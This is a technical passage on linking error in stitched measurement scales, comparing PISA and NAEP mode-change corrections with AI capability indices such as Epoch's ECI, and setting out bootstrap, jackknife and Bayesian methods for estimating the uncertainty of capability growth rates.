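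NAEP was still adding linking error in 2024. NCES's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* describes a correction for comparing grade 12 results with those from the paper tests of 2005 to 2015 and with those from 2019, which combined paper and digital tests. NCES's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Science at Grade 8* describes the same practice.

NAEP's figure therefore can't substitute for PISA's. Testing more students in the bridge study would reduce NAEP's figure, but wouldn't show whether other anchor items would have given a different trend. However, unlike the spread between anchor items, a bridge study can detect a change that makes every question harder by the same amount.

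The correction assumes, as Bailey states, that the new format affects all students equally. There is reason to doubt this. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) warns that moving to computers may affect some subgroups differently. If the switch lowered scores more for students who rarely use computers, a single conversion would set the overall average correctly but make those students appear to have declined. AIR still recommends a bridge study unless officials decide in advance to break the trend.

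Linking error also affects US state tests. An analysis that compared them with NAEP estimated the reliability of the state tests' two-year trends at 0.49 to 0.61. Roughly half of the variation in those measured trends was therefore noise, which the analysis attributed to linking error. NAEP's two-year trends had a similarly low reliability of 0.45, but because of sampling error. The state tests showed more progress than NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years.

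### What do the published errors leave out?

When most countries moved to computers in 2015, PISA also began to treat questions left unanswered at the end of a test as if the student had never received them, instead of marking them wrong. The OECD did not recalculate its past results under the new rules, and relies on the linking error to account for the uncertainty from these changes. But the method assumes that the shifts in countries' scores average out to zero. If the new format had made the test harder for everyone, all the trends would have been too low, and the linking error would not have included this bias.

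The test's content also changes when PISA revises its framework, which describes what a subject should cover. Anchor items written for the old framework can't represent the new content. The OECD acknowledges that differences in mathematics results between 2018 and 2022 partly reflect how students did, relative to other countries' students, on the skills the new framework emphasises. A country could therefore fall behind others without its students getting worse at the old questions.

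Linking error also does not cover changes in who takes the test. If a country brings more 15-year-olds into school, its average may fall because the test now includes students it would previously have missed. The OECD publishes trends adjusted for this. One version assumes that all the 15-year-olds outside PISA's coverage would have scored below the level under study, such as the median.

Analysts' choices add further uncertainty. A reanalysis of PISA mathematics from 2003 to 2012 varied four of them:

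- the questions: all 158 that PISA had used, or only the 34 that appeared in all four rounds
- the countries used to estimate question difficulty, with four options
- the link: all rounds fitted together, or each fitted separately and then joined in a chain
- the statistical procedure for estimating difficulty, with two options

These give 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, and the researchers calculated every country's averages under each one. For 13 countries examined in detail, the average standard error was 2.36 points with the OECD's method and 3.73 after including the variation between the 32 analyses. The largest change to a country's result from averaging over the analyses was 4.4 points, for Finland in 2012.

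The choice of questions had the largest effect on countries' averages and trends, while the other three choices had little effect. Germany's 2003 average, for example, was about 503 with all the questions and about 505 with the 34 common ones. This supports estimating error by varying the anchor items, since changing only the statistical methods would miss most of the variation.

The researchers also built wider intervals, running from the lowest limit in any of the 32 analyses to the highest. These intervals overlapped for some countries that the OECD's method had separated, such as Germany and Iceland in 2003. The overlap overstates the problem for rankings, because a choice that raises one country's average often raises the other's too. Germany could be ahead of Iceland in all 32 analyses and their combined intervals could still overlap. In a separate comparison of linking methods, von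 Davier and colleagues found in 2019 that the countries' order in mathematics hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994.

Trends are more fragile because many are only a few points. In the earlier example, the 8-point gain had a standard error of 3.5 points before linking error was included, so it exceeded the significance threshold by only about 1 point. An analyst's choice that lowered the gain by 2 points would have made it statistically insignificant.

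## How do AI capability indices put different benchmarks on one scale?

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, its public index, the ECI, places AI models and 41 benchmarks on one scale. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, but few models have informative scores on both old and new ones, so the links across long periods are weak.

### The equation behind the ECI

The ECI uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of AI model m on benchmark b as:

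expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b)))

Benchmarks can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. An AI model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

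Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the ECI, used average scores because many benchmarks don't come with question-level results. They acknowledge that this makes the weighting partly arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would about double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

### Fitting a mostly empty table

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity that this older method minimises:

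Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × [ Σ (slope_b² + difficulty_b²) + Σ capability_m² ]

For M AI models and B benchmarks, the fit has M + 2B unknowns. Two of these only set the scale's origin and unit, which leaves 253 to estimate from the paper's 1,324 scores.

The term after the plus sign penalizes large values. The penalty is small. A capability of 2.65, the paper's estimate for GPT-5, adds about as much to the total as mispredicting a single score by 5 percentage points. The penalty hardly affects the estimate for an AI model with several scores in the middle range. But if an AI model scored 100% on every benchmark it took, a higher capability would always fit slightly better. Its estimate would have no upper limit without the penalty, so the penalty would largely determine the result.

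Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of one best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The new method treats every capability within a very wide range as equally likely beforehand, so it doesn't pull capabilities towards zero. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is:

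standard deviation of a score = 2 × noise_b × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Scores vary most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Neither method uses release dates or computing power, so the rise in the index over time is not built into either method.

### Comparing AI models that share no benchmark

An old AI model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, while a third model shares one with each of them.

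| AI model | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1. On benchmark P, Old is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and Middle is 2 units above it, so Middle is 3 units ahead of Old. On benchmark Q, Middle is 2 units below the difficulty and New is 1 unit above it, so New is 3 units ahead of Middle. New is therefore 6 units ahead of Old.

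This result depends entirely on Middle. For example, P might be a coding test, and Middle's developer might have concentrated on coding. If Middle's general capability would have earned it only 73% on P, the true gap between Old and New is 5 units, so the estimate is 1 unit too large even if the scores of Old and New are exactly right.

Middle serves the same purpose as anchor items in PISA, and using more AI models like it reduces the linking error, just as adding anchor items does. If AI models' advantages on P relative to Q have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the linking error is 1 unit with one bridging AI model and 0.25 units with sixteen whose advantages are independent. Sixteen AI models from one developer would reduce the error by less, because their advantages are probably not independent.

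The four scores also can't determine the slopes. If Q had a slope of 2, Middle and New would be 1.5 units apart, and New would lead Old by 4.5 units instead of 6. In the real index, AI models with many scores help determine the slopes. For a benchmark with few scores, the penalty or the prior assumptions have more influence on the slope.

### Where is the overlap thin?

The number of shared scores can overstate how strong a link is, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified calculation that divides a benchmark's noise by the steepness of its curve. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place an AI model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the ECI scale, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows more than fivefold because the curve is much flatter near 95%. If noise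 also shrinks near 100%, as Epoch's current method assumes, the uncertainty grows only about 2.3-fold.

Epoch now includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable. This excludes models whose position on the scale would be mostly guesswork, but it doesn't guarantee a good link between distant years. At launch, the ECI left out models from before 2023 because they had too few scores.

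A larger collection of scores, assembled to extend the index, has only 6% of its cells filled. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks have no results for AI models released after mid-2024, and most of the last models tested on them already scored around 90%. By contrast, most AI models tested on newer benchmarks do badly, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes the estimated difficulties of those benchmarks too high.

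The most useful additions would be benchmarks on which neither old nor new AI models score close to 0% or 100%. Filling in the missing scores on existing benchmarks would not help much by itself, because many of them would be close to 0% or 100%.

A benchmark with a shallow slope can cover a wider range of capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174, the record reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). With the slopes and difficulty given above, their expected scores would be about 23% and 91% on WeirdML, but 4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. WeirdML could therefore link the two AI models directly, while ARC-AGI could barely do so. But with a shallow slope, the same amount of noise in a score corresponds to more ECI points.

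### What does fixing two AI models do to the errors?

Instead of fixing its scale with a benchmark, as the paper did with WinoGrande, the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other value follows from the raw capabilities:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (capability of GPT-5 − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Epoch applies this conversion separately to each set of plausible values that the Bayesian method produces. The two reference AI models always score exactly 130 and 150, so they appear to have no error. Their raw capabilities are still uncertain, and the conversion passes that uncertainty on to the scores of all the other AI models.

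Suppose that every raw capability has an independent standard error equal to 1 ECI point. If t is an AI model's distance above 130, divided by 20, its standard error on the final scale is approximately:

√(1 + (1 − t)² + t²)

| ECI | Standard error after fixing the two AI models |
|---|---|
| 110 | 2.4 |
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0 |
| 140 | 1.2 |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 0 |
| 160 | 1.9 |
| 174 | 2.7 |

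The formula doesn't apply to the two reference AI models, whose errors cancel exactly. The error grows with distance from the fixed points, so the newest AI models get wide intervals partly because two older models set the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The raw errors are not independent, because the AI models share many benchmarks, so the real figures could be larger or smaller.

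As with two countries in PISA, much of this error cancels in a comparison between two recent AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, 8 points below Fable 5.2. Under the same assumptions, the difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two models' errors as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points. An analyst can avoid this mistake by calculating the difference within each set of plausible values from the Bayesian method.

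The choice of reference AI models also changes the size of an ECI point. Ho and colleagues gave the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a raw capability of 1.81, the October version 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. Their estimated growth of 0.55 raw units a year becomes 13 ECI points a year if the June version is set to 130, and 16 if the October version is. A growth rate in ECI points is measured relative to the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5, so any error in the size of that gap also affects the growth rate.

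### Published intervals and revised scores

Epoch AI publishes the average of each AI model's plausible ECI values, along with a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In Epoch's data on record-setting models, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The earlier o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, with an interval of 133.0 to 138.0.

The current method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so its intervals include part of the linking error as well as the noise in an AI model's own scores. But it treats an AI model's unusual strength on one benchmark as unrelated to its strength on others. If an AI model does unexpectedly well on five coding benchmarks, the method counts five separate pieces of evidence when there may be only one. PISA made the same mistake when it treated questions about the same passage as independent.

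Epoch adds a bootstrap for its domain-specific indices, which cover areas such as mathematics and software engineering. For each set of plausible benchmark difficulties and slopes, it resamples every AI model's benchmark results ten times and re-estimates that model's capability each time.

Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, an AI model's ECI can change without the model being retested. In the earlier example, suppose another AI model takes both benchmarks and scores 88% on P and 27% on Q. These scores imply that Q is 3 units harder than P, while Middle's scores implied 4 units. If the fit settles on 3.5 units, New's lead over Old falls from 6 units to 5.5, even though their own scores haven't changed. The *FAQ* describes such shifts as slight. Epoch AI may also change the two reference AI models.

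Changes in the rules can have larger effects. In the paper's results, the gap between o1-mini and o1 was 14% to 18% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, depending on the version of Sonnet. In Epoch's data on record-setting AI models, o1 has an ECI of 142.7, which makes the gap between o1-mini and o1 6 points, or 30% of the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5. Part of the change may come from how the two calculations treat reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long an AI model thinks before it answers. The paper scored the high-effort versions separately, whereas the ECI gives each AI model a single value based on its best score on each benchmark.

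The probability distribution in the Bayesian method can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to this choice.

A noise level of 0.1 is typical for a benchmark under Epoch's prior assumptions. At that level, if Epoch recorded a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the formula would make an expected score of 99% about nine times more plausible relative to one of 95%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those two expected scores are about 8 ECI points apart, though an AI model's other results would limit the effect on its final score. Under least squares, the same change would have made almost no difference, because it moves the recorded score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

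### Anthropic's AECI and METR's MCI

Anthropic built its internal index, AECI, by adapting Epoch's code. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about Epoch, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal data to the public data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values.

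If Anthropic has run mainly Claude models on its internal benchmarks, those models provide nearly all the links between the two sets of data. A strength that Claude models share, such as coding, could then make internal coding benchmarks look easier than they are. This would most affect comparisons between Claude and other developers' models. Anthropic can also run its older models on its new benchmarks. If it does, and the scores are not all close to zero, comparisons among Claude models could be more reliable than in the ECI.

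Outsiders can refit the ECI using Epoch's public code, but they can't refit an index built mostly on internal benchmarks. METR used AECI in its assessment of Anthropic, with much more access than the public has. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment.

METR has its own index, MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its statistical method in an appendix to METR's November 2026 update. To the extent that MCI combines results from different tests, its linking error depends on how many AI models took both the older and newer tests, and on whether their scores were far enough from 0% and 100% to be informative.

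### Is one scale enough?

All these calculations assume that a single number can describe an AI model's capability. If that were exactly true, it wouldn't matter which benchmarks linked two AI models, apart from noise.

Epoch AI tested how closely benchmarks agree when ranking AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but these figures are partly circular because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

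The correlations support using one scale for long-run comparisons, but they are weaker evidence for comparisons among the leading AI models of a single year. Epoch notes that AI models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. Suppose AI models' general capabilities have a standard deviation of 3 units, and their results on each benchmark deviate independently from those capabilities with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Two benchmarks will then have a correlation of 0.9. Among AI models whose capabilities have a standard deviation of only 1 unit, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the benchmarks are just as good.

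The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 also suggests that strengths cluster by category. If so, a link made entirely of coding benchmarks would be biased, and adding more coding benchmarks would not reduce the bias. An analysis cited by Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which one factor resembled general capability and another separated out AI models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

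The choice of benchmarks can affect how an index ranks models. In recent scores, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If Epoch added enough software benchmarks to the index, the overall order could reverse without any change in either model.

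One extension of the index replaces the single scale with four, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of humans as test-takers. The four-scale version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did, and the margin was about 30 times its stated uncertainty. This is strong evidence against putting humans and AI models on one scale together, because humans tend to find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. It is weaker evidence on whether AI models alone need four scales.

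Using four scales also makes linking harder, because each one needs its own overlap between old and new AI models. The scale for older question-answering tests has almost no overlap, so its estimates for recent AI models come from the statistical model's prior assumptions.

When the researchers fitted the four scales to the scores without extra assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of scales. The runs agreed only after the researchers imposed an order on the human groups and assumed that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older AI models differently. The assumption about new releases is reasonable, but it builds some progress into the resulting scores, so a trend fitted to them is no longer independent evidence that AI models are improving.

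## How can the linking error of a stitched AI index be estimated?

The simplest way to estimate linking error is to measure how much the gap between two generations of AI models varies across the benchmarks that connect them. For a whole index, an analyst can resample the benchmarks at random many times and recalculate the index each time. Published checks suggest that changing the benchmarks can move a result outside its stated margin of error.

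### PISA's old formula applied to benchmarks

A benchmark can link two generations of AI models if both score well away from 0% and 100% on it. The benchmark's slope converts those scores into a gap on the index. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a rise from 31% to 50% is a gain of 8 points.

Suppose four bridging benchmarks give estimates of the gap of 8, 10, 13 and 17 points. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 3.9. As in PISA's old formula, the linking error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks, or about 2.0 points.

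Four benchmarks are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval that is too narrow, 8.2 to 15.8 points. Student's t distribution accounts for the small sample with a multiplier of 3.18, which widens the interval to 5.8 to 18.2 points. All four benchmarks show a clear gain, but the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end.

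Some of the disagreement is sampling error. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a slope of 0.1 and scores near 50%, chance gives the gap between two AI models a standard error of about 2 points. Removing the sampling error would lower the linking error from 2.0 to 1.7 points. The total error would stay at 2.0 points because the four gaps already contain both linking and sampling error.

Two independent links of this quality in a chain have a combined error of 2.8 points. If each link covers a gain of 12 points, the total gain is 24, so the error falls from 16% of the gain to 12%. A long trend can therefore give a more precise growth rate than a short one, even though its total gain is less certain in points. This holds only if the errors are independent. If both links use the same benchmarks, and those benchmarks leak further into training data each year, the leakage could exaggerate both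 gains. In the worst case, the errors would add up to 4.0 points.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The formula treats the slopes as known and gives every benchmark equal weight. A real index estimates everything together from a patchy table of scores, so the bootstrap has to repeat the whole process:

1. Draw as many benchmarks as the index contains, with replacement. For the ECI, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, this means 41 draws. A benchmark that comes up twice gets double weight, and on average about 36% of the benchmarks do not come up at all.
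2. Apply the index's inclusion rules again. An AI model that no longer has enough informative scores drops out.
3. Refit every capability, difficulty and slope.
4. Reset the scale with the same reference points.
5. Identify the leading AI models again and refit the trend.
6. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the resulting growth rates is the estimated error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

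Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Ho and colleagues set their scale with one benchmark, WinoGrande, which would be missing from about 36% of draws. Two AI models are better reference points because they stay in the data when only the benchmarks change between draws.

The ECI fixes the scores of two AI models, so the estimated progress between their releases will barely vary from draw to draw. To avoid this, an analyst can divide growth in one year by growth in another within each draw and report the spread of that ratio.

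### Redrawing benchmarks, AI models or both

Every score belongs to both an AI model and a benchmark. Statisticians call such data crossed, and the right way to resample them depends on the question being asked.

Suppose that 40 AI models all take the same ten benchmarks, and an analyst wants to estimate the error of the average score. Scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models and 5 between benchmarks. Variation specific to particular combinations, such as one model doing unusually well on one benchmark, also has a standard deviation of 5 points.

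| What the bootstrap redraws | Question it answers | Estimated error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | None of interest, since it treats all 400 scores as unrelated | 0.4 |
| AI models | How would the result change with other AI models and the same benchmarks? | 0.8 |
| Benchmarks | How would it change with other benchmarks and the same AI models? | 1.6 |
| Both | How would it change if both were different? | 1.8 |

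Redrawing single scores is the easiest option to program, but here it underestimates the error more than fourfold.

Resampling only the benchmarks suits a claim about the past, such as how much the leading AI models improved between 2024 and 2026, because the set of models that companies released is fixed. A claim about the underlying pace of the field also requires resampling the AI models, since companies could have released others. Resampling the models also reveals some linking error. If one model is the only link between two groups of benchmarks, the result will change sharply in the samples that leave it out.

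To redraw both AI models and benchmarks, the analyst draws each separately and then combines the draws. If an AI model comes up twice and a benchmark three times, their shared score counts six times. Art Owen called this the pigeonhole bootstrap in a 2007 paper on data such as film ratings, where every rating belongs to both a viewer and a film. Peter McCullagh had shown in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for such crossed data. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overstate the error because it roughly triples the part of the variance that comes from particular combinations of AI model and benchmark. In the example, this raises the error only from 1.79 to 1.82. In a sparse table, these combinations matter more, so the interval would be somewhat too wide.

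### When a draw breaks the link

Some draws contain no benchmark that connects the old AI models to the new ones. If only one of an index's 38 benchmarks is such a bridge, 36% of draws will omit it. With two bridges, 13% of draws will omit both, and with four, 1.5% will omit all four.

The program may not report a problem when the data contain no information about the distance between two groups, because a penalty on large values, like the one in the least-squares version of the index, still produces an answer. The analyst therefore has to check each draw for a chain of informative scores from the oldest AI models to the newest.

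Discarding the broken draws makes the interval too narrow, because only draws in which the link survived are kept. The analyst can instead resample within groups, so that every draw has the same number of selections from the bridging benchmarks, or multiply each benchmark's weight by a random positive number, which changes its influence without ever removing it. With any of these methods, the share of ordinary draws that break is worth publishing because it shows how few benchmarks connect the parts of the trend.

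A related problem arises in the early years if only two benchmarks cover a period. Half of all redraws then pick the same benchmark twice, and the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by about 29%. This can be corrected, but the t multiplier for two benchmarks is 12.7, so the interval would be too wide to be useful. The growth rate for such a period therefore has no reliable margin of error, even with more bootstrap draws.

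### Benchmarks and AI models that belong together

Related benchmarks should enter or leave a draw together, like PISA questions that share a passage. ARC-AGI and its successor ARC-AGI-2 are an obvious pair. Broader groups, such as all mathematics benchmarks, make sense if companies tend to improve on the whole group at once.

AI models also need to be grouped. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Many were modified or compressed versions of a small number of base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent exaggerates precision.

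An ungrouped bootstrap can greatly understate the error when AI models in the same family have correlated errors. Suppose an index contains 40 AI models in eight families of five, and the errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 models provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the true error is 1.7 times the ungrouped bootstrap estimate.

The same study offers some support for stitched scales. It fitted raw benchmark scores to the size of the AI models, and the slope varied so much between groups of entries that its standard deviation was almost as large as its average. For an estimated general capability, the standard deviation was only about 18% of the average. The result concerns model size rather than time, and it comes from a leaderboard where every model took the same tests. Still, it suggests that a general capability score depends less than raw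 benchmark scores do on which AI models are in the data.

How broad to make the groups is a matter of judgement. Versions of one AI model that differ only in reasoning effort clearly belong together. Grouping everything from one developer is safer in principle, but only a handful of companies release leading systems, and a bootstrap over five groups is crude. Refitting the index without each developer in turn would be more informative, because it would show readers whether, for example, growth slows greatly when Anthropic's models are left out.

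### Record scores favour lucky AI models

Trend lines usually follow the AI models that set a record when they came out, and some of those records are partly luck. If five AI models are equally capable and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the one with the highest score will appear 2.3 points better than it is. With 20 models, it will appear 3.7 points better. An increase from 5 to 20 releases a year would therefore add 1.4 points of spurious progress to the trend.

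The bias can also make growth look slower than it was. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of 782 AI models in order to track prices. The typical standard error was 0.197 for AI models that came out in 2024, but only 0.097 for the 2026 releases. If the number of releases had been the same each year, this fall would have roughly halved the lucky bonus and so lowered the measured growth.

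Selecting a noisy maximum can badly distort other results. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue on a marketplace. The median leading model's share halved in twelve weeks when measured from its level at a fixed age of four weeks, but in four weeks when measured from its highest level in the first twelve weeks. They attribute the difference to selection on a noisy maximum and use the fixed age for their main result.

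An ordinary bootstrap does not remove this bias, because each resample again selects the models that scored highest partly by luck. An analyst can instead choose the AI models for the trend by a rule that ignores scores, such as each large developer's flagship release, and compare the resulting growth rate with the one based on record scores. If the two differ by much, the record-based rate probably reflects a good deal of luck.

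Rankings are even harder to bootstrap. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards with a known true order. Bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% when some were. An alternative method, which tests each pair of systems and counts how many are clearly better or worse than a given one, reached 98% even with ties. Near-ties are common at the top of capability indices, so a bootstrap could easily give too much confidence in which system is first.

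### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The jackknife needs only one refit per benchmark. In the example with four bridges, leaving each one out in turn gives gaps of 13.3, 12.7, 11.7 and 10.3 points. Applying the jackknife formula to these gaps gives the same linking error of 2.0.

The range of those results is often mistaken for the margin of error, which is much larger. In an index with 41 benchmarks and a linking error of 2 points, leaving out one benchmark would typically change the result by only 0.3 points. Even if no single benchmark changes the trend by more than half a point, the 95% interval could still be plus or minus 4 points.

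The jackknife is most useful for finding which benchmarks matter. Leaving out one benchmark rarely breaks the chain, and when it does, it is clear which benchmark was responsible. But the jackknife can hide errors that related benchmarks share. If five mathematics benchmarks have the same fault, leaving one out still leaves four with it. The jackknife also works poorly for results that change in jumps, such as the record holder, because leaving out one benchmark may not change them.

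### How stable is the published growth rate?

Ho and colleagues used a method similar to a bootstrap over benchmarks. They refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Their main estimate was 0.55, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67 based on the scatter of AI models around the trend line.

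How much linking error this implies depends on the share of benchmarks dropped, which the paper describes only as "some fraction". If half were dropped, the spread of the results is about equal to the linking error. If a fifth were dropped, the linking error is twice the spread, because each subset keeps most of the benchmarks and the results vary less.

If they dropped half, and if this error is independent of the scatter around the trend line, the combined 95% interval would be about 0.40 to 0.70 units a year. The true interval could be narrower, because some of the scatter already comes from errors in the capability scores. Even on the wider interval, AI models clearly improved, but it is much less certain whether they gained 0.45 or 0.65 units a year.

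The choice of period matters more. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42. Progress may have been slower in the early years, or the weak links to those years may have compressed the scale, and the growth rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The scores of recent systems barely changed, with GPT-5 going from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62.

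The interval shrank to 0.37–0.46, although the added data were the least reliable in the collection. A longer period makes the estimate of a line's slope more precise, but the calculation takes the capability scores as given, so it ignores the chance that the old scores are all too high or all too low. A narrower interval on a longer trend can therefore be misleading.

Ho and colleagues made several other checks:

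- **Reference benchmark.** Replacing WinoGrande with other benchmarks changed the capability estimates very little. This mostly tests the choice of unit, so it is weak evidence about linking error.
- **Overlap.** Accepting AI models with fewer benchmark scores gave similar results overall, but with more outliers.
- **Shape of the curve.** A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the S-shaped curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%. The data therefore cannot show which shape is right, though the two can space AI models differently near the ends of a benchmark.
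- **Benchmarks that companies target.** AI models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that large developers report than on others, equal to almost three months of progress at the main growth rate. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### What do Bayesian fits add?

A Bayesian fit, such as the one behind the current ECI, doesn't require resampling the data. The analyst instead calculates the trend in each plausible set of values that the fit produces. This works well when little data connects two groups of AI models, because the range of plausible distances between them widens, whereas a bootstrap might fail.

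However, the fit accounts only for the errors that its equations describe. Suppose that 50 new AI models take the four bridging benchmarks from the first example, and that each benchmark's deviation from the average gap is the same for all 50. Only four deviations are independent, so the linking error is 2.0 points. A fit that treats the 200 scores as having unrelated errors would estimate it at about 0.3 points. Testing more AI models would reduce the reported error further without making the link more accurate.

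One remedy is to add a term for each combination of benchmark and generation, so that a benchmark can become easier or harder for a whole generation at once. The other is to combine the two methods by redrawing groups of benchmarks, running the Bayesian fit on each redraw, and taking a few plausible sets from each fit. The spread across all the sets includes both the uncertainty within a fit and the effect of changing the benchmarks. If this spread is much wider than the spread from a single fit, the published intervals leave out most of the linking error.

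### Carrying the error into other results

Researchers also use capability scores as inputs to other calculations, where errors in the scores can do further damage.

To measure how fast AI services were becoming cheaper at constant quality, Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to adjust posted prices. Ten anchor benchmarks connect the older and newer AI models. Zhu estimated their difficulties first and then held them fixed, so any fault in the anchors affects the rest of the scale.

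To include the uncertainty about capability in the price index, Zhu drew 20 plausible capability values for each AI model and calculated the index with each set. Zhu then added the variation between the 20 results to the sampling error. In the main estimate, quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.51 log units a year, or about 40%, with an interval of 10% to 59%.

Six of the nine anchors that could be tested behaved differently for AI models released in different years, even after a correction for scores near the maximum. This is item drift, and leaked test questions could explain it. The study then repeated the calculation without those six anchors. The table also shows two other ways of handling error in the capability estimates. One treats the estimates as exact, and the other, regression calibration, pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for similar AI models.

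| Treatment of capability error | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

In the last two rows, the new estimate lies outside the original 95% interval. The exclusion changed the distances between AI models but hardly changed their ranking, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. Developers of an index sometimes defend it by showing that its ranking is stable, but a growth rate depends on the distances, so a stable ranking is little evidence that the growth rate is right.

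Zhu drew plausible values from benchmark scores alone, without using prices, which weakened the estimated relationship between capability and price to 61% of its strength. This happens because capability is used to explain another variable. In a simple trend, where time explains capability, random errors in the scores make the line less precise but do not flatten it.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimated how much ignoring the error could distort their results. Their Bayesian scale has 200 plausible values for each of 733 AI models, but they used only the average for each model. The typical uncertainty was small compared with the real differences between models, so it could weaken the estimated effect of capability on market share by at most 7%. The effect fell by 10% when they rebuilt the scale from knowledge tests alone, and by 30% when they used only agentic tests, in which an AI model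 carries out long practical tasks. They attributed these drops to the extra noise in scales with fewer tests, but the drops may partly reflect differences in the skills tested. Either way, the choice of benchmarks changed the estimate more than the uncertainty within the main fit could.

### Testing a link by prediction

A link can also be tested directly. If the index has placed old and new AI models correctly, it should predict how an old model will score on a new benchmark it has never taken. If the old model is still available, researchers can run it on the benchmark and compare its score with the prediction.

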